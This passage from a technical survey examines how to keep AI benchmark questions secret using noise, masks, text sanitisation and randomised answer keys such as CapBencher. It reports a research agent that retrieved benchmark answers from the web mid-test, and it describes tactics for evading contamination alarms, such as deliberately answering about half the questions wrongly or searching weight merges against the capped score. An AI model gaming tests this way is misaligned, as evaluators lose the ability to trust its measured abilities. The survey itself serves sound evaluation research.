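These attacks depend on the generative model's training data. When Lei and colleagues replaced Stable Diffusion with a model trained only on images of bedrooms, the similarity at CLIP's last layer fell from 0.93 to 0.72. A benchmark of abstract puzzles might therefore be harder to reconstruct than one of photographs, although the puzzles' simple shapes could make them easier to guess.

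Newer defences are designed to resist such attackers. *PrivDFS* (2025) splits the intermediate values into incomplete shares and adds noise to them, which helps only if nobody collects all the shares. *TrustCLIP* (2026) trains an image model's features to resist a diffusion-based attacker. The features also resisted two attackers not used in this training, but one of them had been trained only on ordinary CLIP features, and a real attacker could retrain on the protected ones.

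A defence that has only resisted known attacks can fail when a better one appears, and by then the evaluator may have stored the noised test set for years. A formal guarantee doesn't have this problem. Tian and Tandon prove that no later computation on the noised data, including any future denoiser, can weaken their guarantee.

### What a noised score measures

With Shredder, the user sets a limit in advance on how much the noise may reduce accuracy, and the system keeps only noise that meets this limit on held-out public images. The loss on the secret images can be larger if they differ from the public ones. The loss also varies between models, which can change their ranking. In the Shredder results, the largest loss is 1.99 points and the smallest is 1.12. If a model that scores 92.0 percent on clean images lost 1.99 points and one that scores 91.5 percent lost 1.12, the second would score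 higher on the noisy images, with 90.4 percent against 90.0.

Each model also takes a different test, because the noise comes from its own gradients and goes into its own intermediate values. A data provider that wants to give every model the same test has to add noise to the images themselves, without adapting it to any model. The score then depends partly on how well a model copes with noise. Here is a made-up example with 1,000 images:

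| Model | Correct on clean images | Correct on noised images |
|---|---|---|
| A | 950 | 600 |
| B | 920 | 780 |

Model A might rely on fine textures, which noise destroys, while model B relies on outlines. B would then score much higher on the noised test even if A is more accurate on clean images, and someone choosing a model for clean images would pick the wrong one.

Tian and Tandon compared an ordinary ResNet-18 with a copy they had trained further on noisy images. On CIFAR-10 with almost no noise, the ordinary network scored 95.0 percent and the copy 93.3. At a radius of 0.1 and ε = 1, the ordinary network scored 26.9 percent and the copy 67.3. A company that knew the noise level could therefore gain about 40 points on a noised benchmark with a model that is slightly worse on clean images.

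### Estimating the clean accuracy

A data provider can try to correct for the noise with public images. It runs the model on clean and noised versions of them and measures two rates: *a*, the share of correctly classified images that the model still gets right after noising, and *b*, the share of misclassified images that it gets right after noising. If the clean accuracy on the secret test is *p*, the noised accuracy should be

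*q* = *a* · *p* + *b* · (1 − *p*), so *p* = (*q* − *b*) / (*a* − *b*).

With *a* = 0.6, *b* = 0.1 and a noised accuracy of 50 percent, the estimated clean accuracy is 0.4 / 0.5, or 80 percent.

This works only if both rates are the same for the secret images as for the public ones. If the secret images are more sensitive to noise and *a* is really 0.5, a model with 80 percent clean accuracy scores 42 percent on the noised test, and the formula gives a clean accuracy of 64 percent. Contamination causes a similar error, since a model that has memorised the public images may recognise them through the noise more easily than new ones. The data provider also has to measure the rates separately for every model.

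Even with the correct rates, the estimate is less precise than an ordinary score. On 1,000 images, a noised accuracy of 50 percent has a standard error of 1.6 points. Dividing by 0.5 doubles this to 3.2, while testing on the clean images would give 1.3. As the noise increases, *a* and *b* get closer together and the error grows. With a standard deviation of 537, the two rates would be practically equal, and the noised score would contain almost no information about the clean one. Noise on the answers is easier to correct for, because the data provider sets the probabilities itself.

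### Averaging away fresh noise

If the data provider adds fresh noise to an image for every test, an evaluator can estimate the original by averaging the noised copies, because the random errors partly cancel. For example, if a pixel has the value 0.6 and four noised copies give 1.1, 0.2, 0.9 and 0.4, their average is 0.65, which is closer to the original than any single copy.

The sum of *k* independent errors, each with standard deviation σ, has a variance of *k*σ². Dividing the sum by *k* divides the variance by *k*², which leaves σ²/*k*, so the standard deviation of the average is σ/√*k*. With σ = 0.5, averaging 100 copies reduces the noise to 0.05, which is barely visible. With the formal guarantee's σ of 537, reducing the noise to 0.1 would take about 29 million copies.

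A data provider that uses practical amounts of noise should therefore reuse a single noised copy of each image. Shredder instead draws new noise on every run to make the noise harder to predict, so each repeated test of the same model gives the evaluator another copy to average.

Saving the noised values and resending them would prevent this for a single model, but not across models. Each model has its own first layers, so the data provider has to compute new intermediate values and add new noise. A company that enters ten models gets ten different noisy measurements of each image and can search for the image that fits all ten. The data provider could instead add noise to the image once and compute every model's intermediate values from that copy, but it would lose the advantage of noise adapted to each model.

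### Masks that are subtracted afterwards

All the noise described so far stays in the data while the model runs, so it affects the answer. A mask is noise that is subtracted after the computation. *Privacy and Integrity Preserving Training Using Trusted Hardware* (Hashemi, Wang and Annavaram, 2021) presents DarKnight, a system that uses masks with a secure enclave and several graphics processors. The data provider encrypts its images and sends them to the enclave, which decrypts and masks them. The graphics processors then do the large matrix multiplications on the masked data.

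In the simplest case, the enclave masks a single value, say 3, with a random number, say 7. It sends 3 + 7 = 10 to one processor and 3 + 2 × 7 = 17 to another. If the model's weight is 2, the processors multiply by 2 and return 20 and 34. The enclave then computes 2 × 20 − 34 = 6, which is 2 × 3. The real system mixes several images, typically four to eight, with one random vector. The mask cancels only in linear operations, so the enclave computes ReLU and max pooling itself, then masks the data again for the next layer.

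The mask cancels except for rounding error, so it barely affects accuracy, however large it is. DarKnight can also detect false results by having the processors compute one extra mixture. Hashemi and colleagues measured its speed for training, not for testing. Compared with running everything inside an Intel SGX enclave, DarKnight was more than eight times as fast for VGG-16, 4.2 times as fast for ResNet-152 and 2.2 times as fast for MobileNetV2.

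Removing the mask is essential. InstaHide, a 2020 method which skipped this step, mixed private images with public ones, flipped the signs of random pixels and trained models directly on the result. Hashemi and colleagues point out that it had no theoretical guarantee and that other researchers soon broke it.

DarKnight's guarantee assumes that only some of the processors share what they receive. Mixing *K* images so that *M* colluding processors learn nothing takes at least *K* + *M* + 1 processors. An evaluator that owns all of them can combine the masked values, as in the example above, where 2 × 10 − 17 gives the original 3. The evaluator doesn't know the multipliers, but with a whole image it could try different ones until a recognisable picture appeared.

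For a secret benchmark, the processors would therefore have to belong to several companies that don't cooperate, and the data provider would have to trust the enclave's manufacturer. The model owner would have to trust the companies that own the processors, because DarKnight gives the processors the model's weights in readable form.

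## Noise added to text: Split-and-Denoise and prompt perturbation

A data provider can add noise to a text by replacing some of its words, or by adding random numbers to the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent the tokens inside a language model. A photograph of a cat still shows a cat if every pixel becomes slightly lighter or darker, but words can't change slightly, and replacing one word or number can change the right answer to a question.

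Weak noise on embeddings is easy to remove because the embeddings lie far apart. Ye, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Reconstruction Attack-Resistant Inference Paradigm for LLM Cloud Services*, mixed the embeddings of up to eight random tokens in random proportions and looked up the token closest to the result. In all four models, the closest token was almost always one of those in the mixture. An evaluator can therefore undo weak noise by replacing each noised embedding with the nearest real one. Noise strong enough to prevent this usually turns the word into a different one.

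### Metric differential privacy

Ordinary local differential privacy would have to make the number 12 almost indistinguishable from every other word in the vocabulary. Most methods for text use a weaker standard, metric differential privacy, in which the protection depends on the distance *d* between two originals:

Pr[*R*(*x*) ∈ *S*] ≤ e^(ε · *d*(*x*, *x*′)) · Pr[*R*(*x*′) ∈ *S*].

For numbers, *d* can be the ordinary difference. At ε = 1, an original value of 12 can be at most 2.7 times as likely as 13 to produce a given noised value. For 12 and 22, the ratio can reach about 22,000. The evaluator learns roughly how large the number is but can't be sure of its exact value. For words, *d* is usually the distance between embeddings, so the noise tends to replace a word with one that appears in similar contexts.

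Suppose a benchmark contains the question "Sam has 12 apples and eats 5. How many does he have now?" Replacing words and numbers with close neighbours could have these effects:

| What changes | Text the model receives | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Sam has 12 apples and eats 5. | 7 |
| Name and fruit | Ben has 12 pears and eats 5. | 7 |
| Numbers | Sam has 13 apples and eats 4. | 9 |
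| Verb | Sam has 12 apples and buys 5. | 17 |

A model that answers the third or fourth version correctly gets no credit under the original answer key. Even mild noise often causes this. In a standard method, the chance of replacing a number *x* with *i* is proportional to e^(−ε|*x* − *i*|/2). At ε = 1, with whole numbers from 1 to 100, the number that replaces 12 is within 3 of it 83 percent of the time, but the right answer to the noised question remains 7 only about 14 percent of the time.

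The guarantee also covers only one word at a time. *The Double-edged Sword of LLM-based Data Reconstruction* (Meisenbacher, Bodea and colleagues, 2025) adds up the values of ε for a whole text, so a 40-word question at ε = 3 per word has a total of 120. Replacing words one by one also reveals the exact length of the original.

Ye and colleagues measured how much accuracy was lost when they replaced every token in a question with its nearest neighbour and, separately, when they added noise to the embeddings. The table gives the accuracy of Llama-3-8B in percent.

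| Benchmark | Original text | Nearest neighbours | Noised embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 77.8 | 5.5 | 2.0 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 55.5 | 0 | 0 |
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a passage) | 84.3 | 76.5 | 56.6 |

The replacement did fairly little harm to reading comprehension, but it moved Gemma-2-9B from second of five models on BoolQ to last. Adding noise to the embeddings did even more harm, although Ye and colleagues found that it gave almost no protection.

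### Split-and-Denoise

Mai, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *Split-and-Denoise*, tried to repair the damage after the model has run. The system, first published in 2023, works as follows:

1. The client, which would be the data provider in a benchmark, looks up the embeddings of its tokens in a copy of the model's embedding table.
2. It adds noise in a random direction to each embedding and shortens the result if it exceeds a fixed length.
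3. The server runs the rest of the model on the noised embeddings and returns a single list of numbers that summarises the text.
4. The client passes this list through a denoiser, a small transformer that estimates what the model would have returned without noise.
5. A classifier on the client's side turns the cleaned list into an answer.

The server trains the denoiser in advance on public text with artificial noise. Mai and colleagues call their privacy parameter η (eta) instead of ε, and a larger η means less noise. The table shows the accuracy of BERT-Base in percent.

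| Task | η = 100 | η = 500 | No noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA: is the sentence grammatical? | 68.8 | 69.4 | 75.1 |
| QQP: do two questions mean the same? | 66.7 | 68.8 | 72.8 |
| MRPC: do two sentences mean the same? | 68.9 | 72.5 | 74.2 |
| RTE: does one text imply another? | 59.2 | 61.0 | 61.6 |

The losses averaged 4.3 percent for BERT models, 4.5 percent for T5 and 5.3 percent for GPT-2. They look small partly because the unprotected scores are low too. On MRPC at η = 100, BERT-Base scores barely above the 68 percent or so it would get by always answering "yes". The scores of three BERT models of different sizes spanned 4.7 points on MRPC without noise and 0.6 points at η = 100, which would make the models hard to distinguish in a benchmark.

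The formal guarantee at η = 100 is very weak, because the ratio in the definition can reach e¹⁰⁰ for two embeddings a distance of 1 apart. The evidence for privacy comes from a simulated attack that looked up the nearest token to each noised embedding. For BERT, the attack recovered less than 1 percent of the tokens at η up to 500. T5 resisted the same attack only at an η of about 0.1 or less, but values of η can't be compared between models because the distances between embeddings differ from model to model.

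A more serious problem for a benchmark is that the denoiser can recover the original text's embeddings. Its inputs are the server's output, the noised embeddings and the exact noise, which it can subtract. It could therefore learn to do part of the task itself. On QQP at η = 100, BERT-Base had an AUC of 0.675 with Split-and-Denoise and 0.535 with an older method that has no denoiser, where random guessing would give 0.5.

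The T5 results are stronger evidence. At η = 0.001, T5-Large still scored 57 percent on RTE, compared with 62 percent without noise. Mai and colleagues estimate that the noised embeddings contain almost no information about the originals at that setting. The server therefore can't have contributed much, and any accuracy above guessing must come from the client's side. A data provider would then be scoring the denoiser more than the model. The company under test would also supply the denoiser, and could make it better at the task than the model.

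The system returns one embedding (a numerical summary) per text, so it can't write answers. Mai and colleagues expect that errors would build up if it generated text, because each new token depends on the ones before it. They also tried models with about 7 billion parameters and found that accuracy still needed improvement.

### Fewer bits and a trained prompt

*Differentially Private and Communication Efficient Large Language Model Split Inference* (Gu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) presents DEL, a system that moves the work of correcting for the noise to the server. The client first compresses each embedding, from 4,096 numbers to 128 for Llama-3-8B. It then rounds each number at random to one of a few levels, which adds noise and saves bandwidth.

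The one-bit version has only two levels, *A* and −*A*. The client sends *A* with probability (*A* + *v*)/(2*A*), where *v* is the true value. If *v* is 0.05 and *A* is 0.5, it sends 0.5 with probability 55 percent and −0.5 with probability 45 percent. The average is still 0.05, but a single sent value reveals little about *v*. A larger *A* brings the probabilities closer to 50 percent and hides more.

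The server expands the numbers back to full embeddings and puts a soft prompt in front of them, which is a list of 100 artificial embeddings it has trained to help the model handle the noise. In one test on WikiText-2, the soft prompt lowered Llama-3-8B's perplexity from 2,739 to 16.8.

The formal guarantee in that test was again very weak. Gu and colleagues measure it with a parameter μ, where the attacker's task is like telling apart two bell curves whose centres are μ standard deviations apart. The curves hardly overlap even when μ is 5, and in this test it was 52. In their main comparisons, they therefore set the noise by the share of tokens that an attack recovers.

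### InferDPT: a second model rewrites the answer

*InferDPT* (Tong, Chen and colleagues, 2023) is a system for models that the user can reach only through an API. It replaces the words of a text, sends the altered text to a large model such as GPT-4 to continue, and repairs the continuation with a smaller model on the user's computer.

To replace a token, the system adds noise to its embedding and measures how far the embedding has moved. Every token within that distance of the original becomes a candidate, and the system is more likely to choose nearer candidates. At ε = 6, it is at most about 20 times as likely to choose the nearest candidate as the farthest. The formal privacy guarantee applies only among the candidates for that token. In one of the paper's examples, "Sam lives in downtown Boston" becomes "Mary lived in town Broadway" at ε = 6 and "Ben lives at urban Boston" at ε = 10.

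The local model then receives the original text and GPT-4's continuation of the altered text, and writes a continuation that fits the original. Tong and colleagues report that at ε = 3 the results were comparable to GPT-4's own on three measures of text quality, but the local model may be writing the continuation itself rather than relying on GPT-4's.

Gu and colleagues tested this by comparing InferDPT with its local model alone. The table shows their results on WikiText-2 with Llama-3-8B as the large model. The score measures how similar the generated text is to the real continuation.

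| Tokens the attack recovers | DEL | DEL, soft prompt trained on other text | InferDPT with Llama-2-7B as local model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.562 | 0.514 | 0.742 |
| 10% | 0.720 | 0.642 | 0.741 |
| 15% | 0.770 | 0.735 | 0.748 |
| 20% | 0.783 | 0.756 | 0.735 |

Without any protection, Llama-3-8B scored 0.773 and the local model alone scored 0.772. InferDPT's score barely changed with the amount of noise. With a weaker local model, DialoGPT, it fell to between 0.515 and 0.519, close to DialoGPT's own 0.520. Gu and colleagues conclude that the local model largely ignores the large model's noisy text. A benchmark run through InferDPT would therefore give nearly every company the score of the data provider's own local model.

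DEL does use the large model, but at 20 percent it scores higher than the same model without noise. This advantage probably comes from training the soft prompt on the same dataset's training data, since it disappears when the prompt is trained on other text. In a benchmark, the score would depend partly on how well each company had trained its soft prompt and whether it had text similar to the secret questions.

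### Hiding names and numbers

Many prompts contain only a few sensitive details. Roy Chowdhury, Glukhov and colleagues (2025), in *Prϵϵmpt*, protect those and leave the rest of the text readable. Their system, usually spelled Preempt, uses a language model to find the sensitive details and treats them in two ways:

- Names, card numbers and similar details get format-preserving encryption, which turns a 16-digit card number into another 16-digit number. The user can decrypt these details when they appear in the model's answer.
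- Ages, salaries and other values that affect the answer get noise under metric differential privacy. The user can specify how values depend on each other. If an annual salary is 12 times a monthly one, the system adds noise to the monthly figure and recalculates the annual one.

Translations of altered sentences were about as good as those of the originals, but numerical questions were harder. On ConvFinQA, a benchmark about financial reports, GPT-4o's median error was 0 with the true figures, 2.4 percent at ε = 2, 4.1 percent at ε = 1 and 40 percent at ε = 0.1. Roy Chowdhury and colleagues had to measure error instead of checking for exact answers, because a model that calculates perfectly with noised figures still gives a slightly different result. But by this measure, a model that makes a small arithmetic mistake may look as good as one that makes none.

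A benchmark provider could avoid this problem by recalculating the answer key from the noised numbers, at least for questions that can be solved with a formula. The provider would then be giving the evaluator a complete new question with a known solution method.

*SharedRequest* (Mai, Gao and colleagues, 2026), which shares two authors with Split-and-Denoise, hides the real question among decoys. Users mark the sensitive part of a question, such as "cybersecurity" in a request for career advice, and encrypt it so that only the company running the model can read it. An intermediary groups questions with the same wording, adds versions with other plausible details, shuffles them all and sends them to the company. Each user keeps only the answer to the real question.

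Because the model answers the original question, accuracy hardly changes. On business questions from MMLU, a public multiple-choice benchmark, GPT-4o scored 0.900 out of 1 with SharedRequest and 0.899 without it. When users first simplified their questions to make them easier to group, the score fell to 0.848. InferDPT scored 0.712 at ε = 1 in the same comparison.

Trained classifiers picked out the real questions with scores of up to 63 percent, or about 80 percent when the intermediary didn't filter out implausible decoys. With a benchmark, though, the evaluator can log the whole mixture and train on all of it without identifying the real questions. The decoys also cost money to answer. SharedRequest reduces that cost by up to 5.6 times when many users ask questions with the same wording, but most benchmark questions have their own wording.

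### Recovering the original prompt

An attack that looks at one token at a time misses the clues in the surrounding text. If a question mentions a court, surveillance and a 1978 law, an attacker can guess much of the rest. *On the Vulnerability of Text Sanitization* (2024) formalises this idea. It derives limits on how often the best possible attacker succeeds, with and without context, and turns them into practical attacks.

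Language models are good at such guessing. In an example from *Reconstruction of Differentially Private Text Sanitization via Large Language Models* (2024), a fine-tuned model with 1.3 billion parameters reconstructed a passage about the US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court. It identified the court and its connection with electronic surveillance but invented most of the details. A similar reconstruction of a benchmark question would reveal the topic but not the question itself.

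Meisenbacher and colleagues used language models to attack four word-replacement methods, testing them on restaurant and business reviews, posts from a mental health forum and Enron emails. The models could often infer the original meaning, which sometimes made it easier to identify the author. In other cases, the model's reconstruction protected the author better than the noised text did, because it obscured the remaining clues. Meisenbacher and colleagues therefore recommend that users run such a reconstruction themselves before sending a text. They also criticise earlier attack research for giving longer texts a larger total ε and for testing only two closely related methods.

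This reply is less helpful for a benchmark because rewriting a question may change its answer, whereas a rewritten review can still be good with some details wrong. The rewritten text is also more fluent, which makes it better training material.

Ye and colleagues recovered far more from systems in which the user runs the first layers of a model and sends the output without noise. They measured the overlap between the words of the recovered text and the original, where 1 means all the words match. For Llama-3-8B, looking up the token closest in direction to each output gave 0.88 after 10 layers. The lookup works because the early layers barely change a token's direction. After 25 of the model's 32 layers, it gave only 0.23, but an attack that searched for an input producing the same output reached 0.84.

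Their own defence reduces the overlap to 0.45 after 10 layers. In each of the first nine layers, the user divides every token's numbers by a random factor, between 1 and 1.2 for Llama-3-8B. This makes the original token harder to recognise, while the model's normalisation steps undo most of the effect on the answer. Llama-3-8B's accuracy fell from 77.8 to 72.6 percent on GSM8K and from 55.5 to 51.2 percent on HumanEval. The simpler methods reduced accuracy much more.

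The defence has no formal guarantee, and the data provider would need the first 10 layers of the model. Even a reconstruction with an overlap near 0.5 can reveal a lot. In one with an overlap of 0.53, the words "Indianapolis", "motor speed", "museum" and "golf" are readable, which suggests that the passage is about the Indianapolis Motor Speedway and its museum.

### Using these methods for a secret benchmark

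No published study appears to have used any of these methods to score models on a secret benchmark. The experiments above use public datasets or examples made for the purpose, and most are meant to protect personal details. Changing a patient's name can leave the meaning of a medical question intact, but keeping a benchmark secret requires hiding what its questions mean.

Hiding test questions from the company with noise is difficult because the model can only answer questions that still make sense, and the company can train on any that do. Encrypted language models avoid this conflict.

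Changing the question may still limit how much a company gains on the original by training on a noised version. Schaeffer and colleagues' contaminated models gained nothing on problems that had been reworded or given new numbers. But those models were small, and a larger one trained on many noised versions could learn the method that the questions are meant to test.

Noise is more promising for tasks where changing some words doesn't change the answer. In *Anti-adversarial Learning*, Li, Yin and colleagues (2025) replaced personal details and some other words in film reviews, and GPT-4o-mini correctly classified 84.8 percent of the reviews as positive or negative, 2.75 percentage points fewer than with the original text. An older method that chose replacements by distance and word frequency reached 58.9 percent. The newer method uses the correct answer and a small model on the user's computer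 to choose the replacement words to which that model's result is least sensitive. A benchmark altered this way could favour models that resemble the small one.

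## Noise added to the answer key: CapBencher

Adding noise to a test question can change its right answer. A data provider can avoid this by leaving the question readable and randomising the stored answer instead. *CapBencher* (Ishida, Lodkaew and Yamane, 2026) uses this idea to publish a benchmark without its true answers. They first proposed it in a 2025 ICML workshop paper, *How Can I Publish My LLM Benchmark Without Giving the True Answers Away?*, and *CapBencher* followed at the main conference in 2026.

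### Several correct answers and one stored key

The data provider adds an instruction to each question that makes several answers equally correct, then picks one of them at random and stores it as the key. The apple question might become: "Sam has 12 apples and eats 5. How many does he have now? Give the result, or the result plus one, chosen at random." Both 7 and 8 are now correct, but only the stored answer earns credit.

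| Calculation | Correct answers | Stored key | Credit for the plain result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 − 5 | 7 or 8 | 8 | No |
| 6 × 4 | 24 or 25 | 24 | Yes |
| 30 / 2 | 15 or 16 | 15 | Yes |
| 9 + 8 | 17 or 18 | 18 | No |

Even a model that can solve every question can only guess which answer the provider drew. It scores 50 percent on average, whether it always gives the plain result, always adds one or varies its choice. With *L* equally likely correct answers, the highest expected score is 1/*L*. The provider draws the key once and keeps it fixed, so anyone can download the benchmark and score a model on their own machine.

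The draw has to come from an ordinary random number generator, because language models are bad at choosing randomly. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, asked GPT-4o to flip a coin 200 times and got heads 85 percent of the time. If a model with this bias had drawn the key, another model could score 85 percent without having seen the key, by always picking the favoured option. The same bias in the model under test is harmless, since a fair key matches any choice half the time.

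In Ishida and colleagues' mathematics example, the model has to add or subtract one, so the key is never the true result. For multiple-choice questions, they treat the options as a circle, and the key is one of the two neighbours of the true option. A provider that doesn't mind revealing the true answers can keep them and attach a random, irrelevant suffix to each, which still creates a ceiling on scores.

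### Estimating the true accuracy

Let *p* be the model's accuracy on the original questions and *q* its score against the randomised key. If a wrong answer never matches the key by luck, then

*q* = *p*/*L*, so *p* = *L* · *q*.

With two correct answers per question, a score of 40 percent means a true accuracy of 80 percent.

In multiple-choice tests, some wrong answers do match. Suppose there are four options in a circle and the true one is A, so the key is B or D. A model that picks A and moves to a random neighbour matches the key half the time. So does a model that wrongly picks C, because C has the same neighbours. A model that picks B or D moves to A or C and never matches. If the wrong picks are spread evenly, one sixth of them earn credit, and

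*q* = *p*/2 + (1 − *p*)/6 = *p*/3 + 1/6, so *p* = 3*q* − 1/2.

A score of 43.3 percent again corresponds to an original score of 80 percent. Ishida and colleagues prove that, under simple assumptions, the expected score increases linearly with the original score, so a better model has a higher expected score.

The randomness makes the estimate less precise. With *n* free-answer questions, the variance of *L* · *q* is

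*L*² · *q*(1 − *q*)/*n* = *p*(*L* − *p*)/*n*,

compared with *p*(1 − *p*)/*n* for an ordinary test. For a model with 80 percent accuracy, 1,000 questions and *L* = 2, the standard error is 3.1 points instead of 1.3. Getting back to the ordinary precision would take six times as many questions. At 95 percent accuracy it would take 21 times as many, so the method is least suited to benchmarks that models have nearly solved.

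Ishida and colleagues report that the standard deviation rises from about 1.1 to 2.7 points on GSM8K and from about 0.3 to 1.2 on MMLU. The GSM8K figures are what the formula gives for 80 percent accuracy on the benchmark's 1,319 test questions. The researchers consider the increase small compared with the gap between successive generations of leading models, but the gap between rival models of the same generation is often smaller.

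### Why this noise can be corrected for

Survey researchers have used a similar method since 1965. Each person secretly flips a coin, answers "yes" if it lands tails and tells the truth if it lands heads. If 20 percent of the answers are "no", the true share of "no" is about 40 percent, because about half of the people who would truthfully say "no" had to say "yes". The researcher can't tell which "yes" answers are truthful, but knows the coin's probabilities and can remove its average effect.

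The same is true of a randomised key. The data provider chose the probabilities, and the draw takes place outside the model, so the randomisation halves the expected score of every model that follows the instruction. But noise on the input affects each model and each sample differently, so the provider can only estimate its effect from public samples.

The correction for the key fails if models differ in how well they follow the added instruction. Suppose model A can solve 90 percent of the questions but leaves a fifth of its answers unchanged instead of adding or subtracting 1. It scores 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5, or 36 percent, so the formula estimates its accuracy at 72 percent. Model B solves 80 percent and always follows the instruction, so the formula correctly estimates its accuracy at 80 percent and ranks it above A.

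When the instruction is to give "the result, or the result plus one", a model that forgets it is not penalized, because the plain result is also correct. But the published answer is then the true result about half the time, and some mistakes count as correct. A model that miscounts 7 as 8 has the same chance of credit as one that counts correctly.

### The contamination alarm

The earlier paper *Is the Performance of My Deep Network Too Good to Be True?* (Ishida, Yamane and colleagues, 2022) estimated the lowest error any classifier could achieve when the labels are uncertain, for instance because people disagree about what an image shows. A model with a lower error may have overfitted to the test set. CapBencher creates the uncertainty on purpose, so the limit is known in advance.

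A clean model can still exceed 50 percent by luck. With 1,000 questions, the number of matches for a perfect solver has a standard deviation of √(1,000 × 0.5 × 0.5), or 15.8, which is about 1.6 percentage points. Such a model would score above about 53.7 percent in only one test in a hundred. The exact binomial threshold is 538 matches for 1,000 questions, 63 for 100, and 5,117 for 10,000. A clean model that solves only 80 percent of 1,000 questions would average 400 matches, so it would almost never cause a false alarm.

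The calculation needs no assumptions about how the model works. A clean model's answers don't depend on the draws, so each correct answer has the same known chance of matching the drawn one. *DyePack* (Cheng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) applies the same reasoning to a small number of marked questions mixed into a benchmark. Each marked question contains one of several trigger phrases, and the stored answer for each phrase is a randomly drawn option. With eight phrases and ten options, a contaminated Llama-3.1-8B gave the drawn option for seven phrases. A clean model would have a 0.000073 percent chance of doing this. The ordinary questions keep their true answers, so the method doesn't hide the benchmark's answers, and a developer who recognises the phrases can delete the marked questions.

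An alarm doesn't show how the model got the key. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that an agent with web access could retrieve the answers to nearly a quarter of the questions in MedMCQA, a medical benchmark, while taking the test. An agent that looked up a CapBencher key this way would also exceed the ceiling, even if its developer had never trained it on the key.

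### What the experiments found

Ishida and colleagues trained Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek models on capped benchmarks of mathematics, knowledge, reasoning and code, including the randomised answer keys. Their scores rose above the ceiling and stayed there as training continued, with larger models passing it after fewer passes through the data. For models without this training, capped scores closely followed the original ones and the rankings stayed stable, so differences in how well models followed the instruction probably had little effect.

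Training on the English version of a benchmark also raised scores in several other languages. In tests on GSM8K and MMLU-ProX, a multilingual benchmark, the alarm detected some of this indirect contamination. CapBencher uses only the final score, and according to Ishida and colleagues it also performed better than Min-k% and Min-k%++, two detectors that need the probabilities a model assigns to each token.

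Another experiment simulated a company that never sees the key but can submit models repeatedly. An automatic search merged the weights of three models in different proportions, using only the score on capped GSM8K to choose the next mixture. The three models scored between 39.9 and 41.0 percent on their own, and the final mixture scored 56.5 percent, which triggered the alarm. The correction formula would put its true accuracy at 113 percent. CapBencher can reveal this kind of gaming but doesn't prevent it, which the Ladder tries to do. The organisers can then run the suspect model on the uncapped benchmark.

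### Contamination below the ceiling

A model that has memorised only part of the key may stay below the threshold. If it has memorised a share *c* of the key and solves the other questions with accuracy *p*, its expected score at *L* = 2 is *c* + (1 − *c*) · *p*/2. The table shows how large *c* must be for the expected score to reach 538 out of 1,000.

| True accuracy | Expected score without contamination | Share of the key memorised at the threshold |
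|---|---|---|
| 100% | 50% | 8% |
| 80% | 40% | 23% |
| 60% | 30% | 34% |
| 40% | 20% | 42% |

A weak model can therefore have more contamination than a strong one without triggering the alarm, and the correction formula doubles the effect of that contamination. A model with a true accuracy of 40 percent that has memorised 30 percent of the key scores about 44 percent. That score is too low to trigger the alarm, and the formula converts it to an estimated accuracy of 88 percent.

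More questions would help only up to a point, because the model's expected score still has to exceed the ceiling. Contamination tests in general may find nothing because they are too weak, and detecting a contaminated share half as large typically takes four times as many questions (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2026, *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?*).

Ishida and colleagues offer an optional extension for partial contamination, in which a trusted evaluator has limited access to the true answers. The evaluator could, for example, look only at the questions where the model gave one of the correct answers. A clean model should match the key on about half of these. Suppose a model with 80 percent accuracy has memorised 100 of 1,000 keys. It gives a correct answer to about 820 questions and matches the key on about 460 of them. Its overall score of 46 percent would not reveal the contamination,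 but a clean model would match at least 460 of 820 keys by luck less than once in a thousand tests.

A malicious company that has the key can avoid the ordinary alarm. It can have its model answer about half the questions wrongly and score 49 percent, which the formula converts to 98 percent.

### Training on the public questions

CapBencher leaves the questions readable, so a developer can solve them and train on the solutions. *TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) showed that a model can do this without an answer key. The model wrote 64 answers to each test question, and the most common one served as the label. Reinforcement learning then rewarded the model for answers that matched this label.

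Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved from 46.7 to 83.4 percent on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, and from 12.9 to 40.2 percent on the 2024 AIME, a school mathematics contest. Its score fell slightly on GPQA, a graduate-level science test. Some of the gain was real skill, since the model also improved on benchmarks it hadn't trained on. With *TTPO* (2026), a newer method of this kind, a 4-billion-parameter model trained on the test problems averaged 61.1 percent, slightly above a model twice its size that hadn't trained on them.

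The alarm can't detect such training, because the model learns to solve the questions without learning which answers the provider drew. With a 50 percent ceiling, Qwen's improvement on MATH-500 would appear as a rise from about 23 to 42 percent.

*On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) analyses a weakness in this kind of training. The most common answer can be systematically wrong, and the developer generally can't tell without outside information. A CapBencher key provides some of that information. If the model's most common answer to the apple question is 12 and the key is 8, the developer knows that 12 is wrong and can drop it from training. In a four-option question, the key rules out two options.

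Ishida and colleagues tested a more direct attack, in which they gave models the noisy key and the randomisation rule and asked for the original answer. This didn't help in most cases, and it helped less when the ceiling was lower. They add that an attacker can't confirm a recovered answer without the true key. However, ruling out most of the wrong answers may be enough for training.

### Hiding the questions and publishing the answers

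Al-Lawati, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Benchmark Datasets should be Contamination-Resistant*, propose the opposite arrangement, in which the questions are encoded and the answers stay readable. The data provider would run each question through a widely used open model and publish the resulting KV cache and one further internal state. Other developers would convert these into a form their own models can use, so that a model could answer without receiving the text of the question. After compression, MMLU would take up about 3.7 gigabytes.

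The proposal works only if nobody can turn the published numbers back into text. Ye and colleagues recovered most of the words of a text from the outputs of Llama-3-8B's layers, though they did not attack a KV cache. Al-Lawati and colleagues argue that known attacks on KV caches work mainly against an older attention design, and they suggest adding noise as a further defence.

They also argue that the published data is useless for training because training normally requires the original tokens. But the answers are readable, so a developer may still be able to measure how well a model predicts them from the cache and adjust its weights to improve those predictions.

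## The alternatives tried on larger models: multi-party computation and secure enclaves

Secure multi-party computation (MPC) and secure enclaves can also hide the questions from the model owner and the weights from the data provider. Researchers have run language models with about 7 billion parameters with both methods. MPC takes less computing time than homomorphic encryption but transfers very large amounts of data. An enclave runs the ordinary model at nearly full speed, but the data provider has to trust the chip and whoever houses it.

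### Five arrangements on one platform

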